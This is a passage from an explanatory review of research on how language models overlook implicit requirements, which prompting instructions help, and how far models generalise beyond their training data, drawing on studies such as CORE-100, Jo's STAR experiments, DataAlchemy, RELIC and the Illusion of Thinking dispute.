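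So ChatGPT did respond to the change of priority, but it kept Docker as its default. The copying is partly defensible, because Sahu and colleagues define easy deployment as needing little effort beyond the standard documentation. They ran the application with three service mesh configurations and confirmed that Istio's default mode, ChatGPT's first choice, was slower than the alternatives. They did not measure the effect of Docker or how long each design took to deploy.

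### Leaving the combination to a solver

Sahu and colleagues instead propose dividing the work. Models extract facts from documents, and experts check these facts and enter them as rules in a system called Kepler. A program called a solver then picks the design by searching for combinations that satisfy every rule. Finally, a model explains the result in ordinary language.

In one example, the solver had to equip a cluster of machines for training AI models. The best-ranked method of spreading traffic, PacketSpray, needs network cards with a large buffer for reordering data, while the fastest way of transferring data needs cards with a different feature. No card on the list had both, so the solver chose the next-best method of spreading traffic and reported the conflict. Such conflicts are easy to miss because each component looks like a good choice by itself.

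The solver can only enforce rules that someone has entered. Without a rule about where the car is, it too would recommend walking to the car wash. Kepler guarantees that a design respects the known constraints, but experts and the models that help them still have to find the rest. The setup of the comparison with ChatGPT also favours Kepler, because the experts who judged the designs had supplied Kepler's rules and rankings.

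### Designing step by step

Another approach is to give the model a design method to follow. In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) used attribute-driven design (ADD). In this method, an architect ranks the requirements, addresses a few at a time, and checks after each round whether the design meets them. They gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a written description of the method and asked it to pause after every step for review.

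While designing a system for selling event tickets, Claude proposed adding a service mesh. When the architect questioned the complexity, Claude agreed that an improved API gateway, the system's entry point for outside requests, would do the same job. The mesh looks like a default choice from large commercial systems, although Claude might have agreed to drop it even if it had been needed. Claude also made the user record unnecessarily complex because it had overlooked the identity service the system was supposed to use, and it corrected the record after a reminder. It largely ignored the venue management system, although its own diagram of the surrounding systems included it.

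Two professional architects reviewed the design against eight requirements. Both judged that it fully met two and failed to meet one, recovery from a system failure. Claude had given individual services their own components for switching to a backup region, but recovery should be organised for the whole system. It also had users start processes such as ticket delivery from the screen, but an event such as a confirmed order should trigger them. Cervantes and colleagues suspect that Claude never read the files with the detailed requirements, so these faults may come from missing information.

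To see what the method contributed, the researchers had Claude design a hotel pricing system with and without it. In two of the three designs made without the method, a service sent prices to outside systems that were supposed to fetch the prices themselves. In the third, outside systems bypassed the gateway. The design made with the method was much more detailed, and the pauses gave the architect a chance to correct it. But each design came from a single run, and nobody scored them blind, so the comparison is better evidence that the method adds detail than that it reduces errors.

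In *Automating Domain-Driven Design*, Eisenreich, Jusic and Wagner (2026) divided domain-driven design into five prompts and tried them on products of FTAPI, a German company that makes secure file transfer software. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each worked from detailed requirements, and three of the company's experts judged the results.

| Step | Task | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
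| 1 | Define the vocabulary | Very useful, though some terms were generic or artificial |
| 2 | List the events in the business | Main events correct, some technical events and special cases missing |
| 3 | Divide the subject into bounded contexts | Good for discussion, often divided too finely |
| 4 | Define the aggregates | Sensible in places, but a poor match for the real system |
| 5 | Choose the technical architecture | Shallow and of little use |

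The models' questions were among the most useful results. GPT-5 asked how many old versions of a file the system should keep and whether a data room could have several owners. A model that asks such questions gets the business rules instead of filling the gaps with defaults. Staff deal constantly with some of the events missing from the second step, but the requirements may not have mentioned them.

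In the third step, Claude separated access control from user identity, and an expert objected that "it definitely depends on each other". The separation was partly due to the prompt, which told the models to question any context that seemed too large but never to question one that seemed too small. The experts did like one of the extra divisions, a separate context for encryption, which their own design lacked.

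The last two steps built on these divisions, so earlier mistakes carried over. If each step preserved 90% of the correct work it received, 59% would be left after five steps. Eisenreich and colleagues also suspect that the conversation was too long for the models to use all of it. By the fifth step, the design had moved so far from the existing system that the experts found it hard to judge. They had helped build that system, which may have made them less open to alternatives. The researchers recommend using the first three steps to prepare a discussion and usually leaving out the last two.

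### Languages and tools chosen by habit

The choice of programming language is easier to measure than the quality of an architecture. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models used Python for 90–97% of their solutions to benchmark problems. Python is a reasonable choice when any language will do, but it was still the most used language in 23 of 40 cases where the project description called for a fast language such as C++ or Rust.

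A model may choose Python because its training data contains so much of it, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, since Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024. Starting in Python can also be reasonable if the first version is only a prototype. Giving a model the same task with and without a strict speed requirement would provide stronger evidence of whether it reasons from the facts of the case.

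Such choices matter more when coding agents make them, because the agents act on them. Amplifying, a group that studies these agents, points out that when a developer tells an agent to add a database, the agent installs one and writes the code that depends on it. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects without naming any tools. Its most common choice was to build something from scratch, which it did in 12 of 20 categories. When asked to add feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), it wrote its own system instead of recommending an existing service such as LaunchDarkly.

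This habit differs from copying the documentation, and it is not necessarily bad. A home-made switch may be ideal for a small project but unsuitable for a company whose marketing staff need to change it without a programmer. Edwin Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* attributes agents' choices to a mixture of training data, project constraints, vendor influence and user settings. Repeating the request with only the marketing staff's need added would show how much the facts of the project affect the agent's choice.

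## Which instructions repair the failure, and which only seem to

Someone who knows that the marketing staff will need to change a switch can add that to the request. But people often don't know which fact a model will overlook, so an instruction that works without naming the fact would be more useful. Researchers have tried several such instructions on the car wash question and similar problems.

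Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. In a routine test, InterviewMate recommended driving to the car wash, while every other assistant Jo tried recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo tried to find which parts of InterviewMate's system prompt made the difference.

### Stating the goal before answering

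Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question about a car wash 100 metres away 20 times with each of six system prompts. One prompt gave the model the role of an expert adviser. Another added facts about a user named Sarah, who is at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. A third added STAR, a framework that job candidates use to structure interview answers. It makes the model describe the situation, the task, an action that achieves the task, and the result. The fullest prompt also included background, such as the car needing a wash after a road trip.

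| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and background | 20 of 20 |

STAR contains no information about the car. Jo's explanation is that once the model has written a line such as "Task: Get your car to the car wash", it naturally goes on to recommend driving. When the prompt combined a role with STAR, the task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and mainly about the person in the three wrong ones. Without STAR, the model can go straight from "100 meters" to "walk", even when the prompt mentions the driveway.

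This fits the way models generate text, but it does not prove that the task line caused the answer. A model that is already likely to recommend driving may also be more likely to write about the car. A direct test would be to write the task line for the model, about the car in one version and about the person in another. STAR also makes the model state the result of its chosen action, and that step alone could reveal that walking leaves the car at home. Jo also did not test a prompt that only told the model to reason for a while before answering. The experiment is therefore evidence for STAR as a whole, not for the task line in particular.

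Jo used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if two prompts worked equally well. That probability is 0.001 for 17 correct answers against 6, so STAR clearly helped more than the facts about Sarah. It is about 0.23 for 17 against 20 and about 0.6 for 17 against 19. Jo credits the facts with a further 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but those gains are two more correct answers and one more. The experiment gives no good reason to think either adds anything to STAR.

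After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without STAR, the model corrected itself at least 95% of the time. With role and STAR, it corrected two of its three wrong answers. With the facts added as well, it gave only one wrong answer and did not correct it. Jo suggests that the model finds it harder to abandon a structured argument for walking, but four wrong answers are too few to support this, and the follow-up question almost reveals the solution.

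### The same framework in a longer prompt

InterviewMate later began to recommend walking in some tests. One of the faults Jo found was that the software treated "should i walk or drive" as nearly identical to "tell me about yourself" because both are 22 characters long, so it could return a stored answer without consulting the model. After Jo fixed this, the model itself still recommended walking.

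Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, therefore tested STAR in two settings with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the original ten-line prompt, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Inside InterviewMate's current prompt of more than 60 lines, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

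Jo thinks the long prompt fails because lines in it such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities" make the model answer first and reason afterwards, so the STAR steps come too late to shape the answer. In one informal test, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

That reply was not among the 40 scored trials, whose results suggest that it was unusual. Jo's software also checked whether each reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. None did with the first profile, while seven did with the second, and five of those still failed. So at most five of the 34 failures could have contained correct reasoning after a wrong answer. In the other 29, the model apparently never wrote the requirement down. It may have answered first and then only defended its answer, but the counts cannot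 show that.

Jo's published prompt also contains no clear instruction to answer first. "Lead with specifics" reads more naturally as a request for concrete detail. The prompt does limit most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. It also casts the model as a candidate answering an interviewer and places STAR in the middle of many other rules. The ten-line prompt differs in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell from the experiment which difference matters. The effects of order and length could be separated by adding only "Give your answer in the first line" to the ten-line prompt in one test, and only the word limit in another.

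Jo did not run Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR either, so we don't know how much of the perfect score comes from the framework and how much from the newer model. The failures inside the long prompt show only that the newer model sometimes gets the question wrong.

An instruction that works perfectly in a short prompt can fail in a product, so a company should test it in the prompt its customers will use. This practical lesson is better supported than the explanation for the failure. Jo also corrected the first study, acknowledging that InterviewMate's original recommendation to drive could not be reproduced and probably had little to do with STAR.

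### When caution looks like a repair

Neither of Jo's studies included a trip on which the car isn't needed. Without such a trip, an instruction can appear to work only because it makes a model recommend driving more often. Suppose a model recommends driving in 80% of cases where the car is needed and 20% of cases where it isn't, and a warning about hidden requirements raises both rates by 10 points. The model's score on a benchmark containing only cases where the car is needed would rise from 80% to 90%, but its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, would still be 0.6.

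Li and colleagues tested for this with the matched pairs of CORE-100. Before each question, they instructed the model either to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The table shows how much each instruction changed the selectivity of four models.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
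|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Six of the twelve changes were for the worse. Only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 remained statistically significant after Li and colleagues corrected for making twelve comparisons. That gain is equivalent to about two more correct answers per hundred, from a model that was already among the best.

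The losses came about in different ways. When GPT-5.4 listed conditions, it chose the constrained action about 5 percentage points more often where the constraint was absent, but hardly more often where it applied. Breaking down the goal made GPT-OSS-120B miss constraints about 5 points more often, without making it any less cautious where there was no constraint.

A fourth instruction, which had a much larger effect, told models to imagine that "the most salient resource or place" in the question was unavailable, then check whether their answer would still achieve the goal. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 over-applied constraints 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with a constraint barely changed. Li and colleagues left this instruction out of their main analysis because it presupposes the contrast that the pairs measure.

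On the older Heuristic Override Benchmark, instructing models to list conditions had seemed to produce a real improvement. GPT-5.4 got 65.8% of the prompts right on all ten tries without the instruction and 74.8% with it. Llama 4 Scout improved from 51.2% to 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same.

Llama's overall score rose only because it did better on prompts without the constraint, where its score went from 28% to 58%. On prompts with the constraint, its score fell from 67% to 57%. The instruction made Llama less cautious and worse at noticing hidden requirements.

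GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain, because it improved by 11 points with the constraint and by 12 without it. Greater caution cannot explain a gain on both. The gain may not be real, since the older benchmark has loosely matched pairs and a model grades the answers. Or the instruction may have helped GPT-5.4 on that benchmark but could not help on CORE-100.

### Answers on the first line

The format of the replies could explain such a difference. CORE-100 requires the model to put its choice on the first line, but the added instructions tell it to think or make a list before answering. A model that follows the format has to choose first and list the conditions afterwards, unless it reasons in a separate chain of thought. Jo suspects that this order disables STAR. On the older benchmark, models replied freely and could write the list first.

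GPT-5.4's results are consistent with this. It missed the constraint in about 8% of its CORE-100 answers, all on presence questions, where listing what the goal requires should help most. Yet all four instructions raised its accuracy on constrained questions by the same 0.4 points. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a clear gain, is a reasoning model, but so is GPT-OSS-120B, which did not improve. The format is therefore at best part of the explanation. Repeating the test with the choice on the last line would show how much the format matters.

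In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot repair the failure, and that a remedy must change how a model's internal representation of the constraint influences its decision. Their evidence about prompts is too narrow to support this conclusion. It covers the same four kinds of instruction, and they acknowledge in the CORE-100 paper that testing one wording of each reveals little about prompting in general.

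Neither Jo nor Li and colleagues tested STAR on matched pairs. STAR might do well on them because, for a trip to buy a gift card, the task line would be about the card, which gives no reason to take the car. It might equally lead a model to write an elaborate case for driving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that STAR helped, was not one of the four models in the CORE-100 test of instructions. Li and colleagues also did not test whether more time for reasoning improves selectivity on CORE-100.

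Stating the requirement outright is more reliable. A third version of each CORE-100 scenario included a clause that stated the requirement but not the answer, for example that the couch "is far too heavy to carry". Li and colleagues compared this clause with a neutral one of similar length, such as one about the couch's grey fabric cover. The useful clause raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by no more than 7 for the others. Every model was right at least 95% of the time when given the useful clause.

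The facts about Sarah's car helped much less, probably because the model still had to work out why they mattered. Stating the requirement avoids this problem, but users who can state it often have little need for the advice. The method is more useful to a company that knows its customers' typical requirements and can write them into the system prompt.

### Guidance drawn from successful reasoning

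Changing the form of the question barely changed models' strategic advice to companies, and the general instructions did little on CORE-100. Instructions written for a particular type of problem might do more. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CORE-100, derived such instructions from traces, which are records of models' reasoning.

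The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes the first version of the study, which used 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The current version has 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 from people. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to search each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking a step or working backwards from the goal. They then looked at the order of these elements.

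On problems that call for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of the models' traces began by reasoning forward from the given facts, which was the most common opening. A model that calculates the walking time before considering what a car wash requires is following this pattern. Successful traces were more likely to begin by picking out the relevant facts and constraints, but this is only a correlation and may partly reflect which problems are easier.

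The researchers also compared people and models on 30 shared problems. People's reasoning was much less coherent when it led to a wrong answer, but the models' reasoning was almost as coherent as when they were right. The models' checking changed more, with wrong traces devoting 71% less of their reasoning to verifying individual steps. A coherent chain of thought is therefore a poor sign that the answer is right, and it is more useful to look at whether the model checked its steps.

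To test whether the successful order helps, the researchers wrote it up as guidance for each type of problem. For a dilemma, they told the model to identify the conflicting values, then think of ways to resolve the conflict, then work out where each would lead. They tried the guidance on 15 open-weight models, with 50 problems of each of 11 types. Each model had originally solved half of its problems and failed the rest, so the test could detect harm as well as improvement. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The ill-structured problems are case analyses, design tasks and dilemmas, which lack a single clear route to a solution.

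| Models, grouped by usual accuracy | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The strongest models gained the most, and the weakest lost accuracy overall. According to The Decoder, the researchers think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use detailed guidance. Results for individual models are less dependable. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B had a large average loss in the first version of the study but a gain of 1.8 points in the current one.

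The gain of 18.8 points on dilemmas needs particular caution. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also worded the guidance. The guidance may therefore have made responses more like Claude's without making them better. The gain of 5.9 points on well-structured problems is more convincing, because most of these have known answers. However, the comparison was with no guidance, so it does not show that this particular order of steps is better than another sensible instruction.

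### Asking a model to correct itself

Another common instruction is to review an answer and try again. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested it in *Illusions of reflection* on eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to supply four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models supplied had to have a single right answer as well as a tempting wrong one, and could not be copied from the existing test.

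On the first attempt, 23% of the questions were valid. The models then learned which questions had failed, explained why, wrote themselves advice and replaced the failed ones. The share of valid questions rose to 44%.

This looks like a large improvement, but the models kept their valid questions, so the share could only stay the same or rise. If each replacement had simply had the original 23% chance of being valid, the share would have reached

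0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.41

Most of the gain could therefore come from having a second try. When the models invented questions from scratch, they ended at 28%, slightly below the 31% the same calculation gives. When they could adapt existing trick questions, they reached 60% against an expected 49%, so reflection may have helped there. The calculation is rough, because the questions that failed probably came from the harder versions of the task. But a direct comparison supports it. Simply telling models to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and only slightly worse than the third.

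When a replacement also failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time. Chance alone would give about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and wrongly stated that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, it argued for the riddle and chose it again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's published questions when asked, so the error looks like a failure to use information the model had.

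In the figures for individual models, the reasoning models and the others both gained about 22 points on average. The grading was strict, because three language models judged each question and one rejection was enough to fail it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders, so the exact pass rates are uncertain.

Self-review gives a model no new information except that something failed. A simulation log, which helped o3 repair its engineering designs, also shows what went wrong. An instruction to "check your work" will probably help more when it includes something to check against, such as a list of forbidden questions or a program's test results.

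### Instructions that go against a model's habits

A good instruction doesn't help if the model ignores it and reverts to its habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens, using 1,012 tasks in English and Chinese that go against the conventions of post-training. One task is to give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another is to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

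The best model, o3, succeeded on 76% of the English tasks, while DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded on 34%. On the English tasks that required deliberate mistakes, o3-mini scored 94% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored zero. The researchers use these tasks to test whether a model can follow an instruction that its training rarely included, and do not present them as tasks that people need done.

Models that reasoned at length usually did better, except in one category that matters for hidden constraints. Each question in this category contains a mistake that the model should point out. In one question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose how many they assemble in total in 20 days. The correct answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The table compares related models on the English tasks.

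| Model (without / with long reasoning) | All tasks, without | All tasks, with | Flawed questions, without | Flawed questions, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 54% | 35% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30% | 49% | 27% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 40% | 50% | 38% | 19% |

In all three pairs, the model with long reasoning did better overall but worse on flawed questions, and the same was true on the Chinese tasks. Long reasoning seems to help a model follow an unusual instruction in the prompt. But in the television example, no instruction tells the model to look for a mistake. It may use the extra reasoning to make one of the options fit, much as reasoning models explained away the altered conditions in familiar puzzles.

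This evidence is limited because there are only 45 flawed questions in each language, the models date from 2025, and the paired models differ in more than the length of their reasoning. The pattern still suggests that "think carefully" is the wrong instruction when the question rests on a false assumption. Telling the model that the question may contain a mistake addresses the problem more directly, though it could also lead the model to find mistakes in sound questions. A fair test would include the same television question with 1,520 among the options.

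### Matching the instruction to the cause

If a model lacks a fact, the user has to supply it or let the model look it up. When the fact concerns the user's own situation, it is better to tell the model to ask questions before giving advice, because the user may not realise that the fact matters.

If the model has the knowledge but does not use it, the most promising instruction is to write down the goal and what it requires before recommending anything. Jo's first experiment is the best evidence for this, although it used only one question and one model. The rest of the prompt should leave room for that step, because a strict word limit or a demand for an immediate verdict may undo the benefit. When the prompt writer already knows the requirement, stating it is safer than relying on the model to work it out.

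When a model notices a requirement but gives it too little weight, it needs a more precise instruction than a reminder to be careful. One possibility is to tell the model to rule out any option that cannot achieve the goal before comparing the rest by distance, cost or convenience. For washing the car, this rules out walking, however near the car wash is. For the gift card, both options remain, and the model can choose based on the short distance. None of these studies tested that instruction, and it would need testing on both errands.

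## What the failures show about generalisation beyond the training data

A model may learn not to recommend walking to a car wash, since the car has to be there, yet still give advice that leaves the boat behind when a boat needs repairing. Whether it applies the lesson to the boat depends on how well it generalises to cases that were not in its training data. A model generalises within its training distribution when it solves new examples of a kind that was common in training, such as the sum of two four-digit numbers that never appeared together. It generalises beyond that distribution when it solves examples of a kind that was rare or absent in training, such as sums of much longer numbers.

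It is hard to tell which problems fall outside the leading models' training data, because their developers do not publish it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a high score may come from reasoning, from exposure to similar problems or from a larger allowance for thinking. The dates of the problems sometimes help to separate these explanations. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better. The 2024 problems had been online for longer, so some models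 may have trained on them.

Even with a complete list of training texts, someone would have to decide which differences make a question new. The question about driving to a tyre shop is worded differently from the car wash question but has the same requirement, that the car has to be there, so whether it counts as new depends on whether we compare the wording or the requirement.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

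Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by training a model themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built DataAlchemy, an artificial world containing only strings of letters and operations on them. One operation, called R here, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another, S, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main experiments, each problem requires two operations in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer, as a very short chain of thought.

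The models solved every new problem that used a combination from their training. The table shows the results for combinations left out of it.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

Applying R twice to APPLE gives NCCYR and then APPLE again, because two shifts of 13 places go once round the alphabet. According to Zhao and colleagues, a model that had never seen this combination instead followed the most similar one from its training, R and then S, which would give CCYRN. Models trained on only one order of R and S also followed that order when tested on the reverse. Their answers were right only because R and S give the same result in either order.

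The researchers also tested the models on operations that never appeared in training, and the models scored zero. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the models had no information about what the new symbols meant.

A little further training fixed the failures on new combinations. The new examples made up about 0.015% of the data, which would be fewer than 70 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that models depend on patterns close to their training data. But a model that learns a combination from so few examples and applies it to other strings is also generalising, even if only to new strings and not to new combinations.

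Models also generalised poorly to new lengths. Those trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and they tended to add or drop letters so that their output had four. Inserting one stray symbol into a question also lowered accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. Let D be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let B be the largest possible loss on one problem and n the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

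test loss ≤ training loss + 2BD + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

The theorem limits how badly a model can do when D is small, but it does not imply that a model must fail when D is large. Once D reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals B, so the formula no longer excludes any result.

The models trained from scratch in DataAlchemy had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained only on letter puzzles. Their training included only three combinations of operations, which is little evidence that operations can be combined freely, whereas a commercial model is trained on countless recombined instructions. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed the same trends after further training on the puzzles, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But those models are also small by the standards of 2026, and their extra training was just as narrow. DataAlchemy is good evidence that a model can write fluent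 intermediate steps without having learned the general rule, but much weaker evidence that broad training cannot teach one.

### Solving hard boards and failing easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model was trained on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, each written as the starting board followed by the tiles to move.

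The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, which it cannot have memorised because there are more than ten trillion boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it played a few moves and then chose a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million boards used as starting points in training most likely included none. The model still saw easy boards during training, because every solution passes through a board one move from solved just before it ends. It normally played that last move correctly at the end of a long solution, but could not play the same kind of move when it started from a nearly solved board.

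Nobody had told this model the rules or the aim of the puzzle. A chat model gets both in the prompt, but that may not be enough. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four general-purpose language models the 8-puzzle, a smaller version on a three-by-three grid, without letting them run code. Even when a separate program supplied only valid moves, none of the models solved any of the puzzles. Practice on sliding tiles seems to have mattered more than knowing the rules, although the four models are now old.

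### New grammars, small and large

A chat model may have been trained on online solutions to a puzzle as old as the 15-puzzle. In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues rule this out by generating new artificial grammars, which are lists of rules for building strings. The model receives a grammar and a string, and decides whether the rules can produce the string. For example, a grammar might define a sentence as an A followed by a B, an A as t43 followed by t51, and a B as t66 followed by t72. These rules can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72", which has t43 and t51 in the wrong order.

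The test has 200 grammars, the largest with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 got 70.4% right, GPT-4.1 Mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, where guessing would get 50%. Most of the eight models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all eight fell to about chance with the largest grammars. The small grammars were just as new to the models as the large ones, so novelty alone cannot explain the decline, and the amount of work must matter as well.

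Standard methods need a number of steps that grows with the cube of the string's length, but the models did not do that work even when they had room for it. Their chains of thought peaked at about a tenth of the permitted length and then got shorter. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the visible reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. As strings got longer, these models moved from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. These guesses are a kind of default answer, which the models used when the proper method became laborious.

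Further training on grammars, strings and correct yes-or-no answers did not significantly improve two small Gemma 3 models. This result probably differs from DataAlchemy's because yes-or-no answers do not teach a model how to carry out a long search. OpenAI's models were tested in April and May 2025, so newer models may handle larger grammars.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public argument about the same kind of decline began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Their accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond about eight discs. Around that point they began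 to write shorter chains of thought, although they were mostly well below their length limits. Giving them a correct algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the models were running out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 discs at most, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. This explains failures on the largest puzzles but not those with eight or nine discs, which Lawsen acknowledges came well before the limit. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion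 of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs.

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had counted these cases as failures when models did not solve them. The revised paper leaves them out. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, yet it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

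Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training because the puzzle is rarer on the web. That is plausible, but River Crossing also requires looking ahead, whereas each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule.

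Other critics objected to the ban on running code. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they did very well in a small number of trials. This is poor evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models may have recalled. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe a more informative case. Without code, o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared the solvable puzzle impossible. With code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after its first plan failed in its own simulation and it chose another. GPT-4o, which could also run code, submitted an invalid solution without noticing. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that having a tool is not enough if the model does not act on the result.

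Small errors that add up may explain much of the collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that slight inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text accumulate until they push it to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible directions for an error. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / rc²)

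where c is the length of the task. Suppose a model solves seven discs 98% of the time. Each further disc roughly doubles c, so the formula gives 62% for eight discs, 22% for nine and 6% for ten. Accuracy can therefore fall off a cliff without any change in how the model reasons.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of repetitive task, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, but failed completely in one case. It doesn't explain some of the Apple results, such as the shrinking chains of thought, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with 10.

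If accumulated error is the main problem, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer led the others by k votes. If the right move has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, it wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

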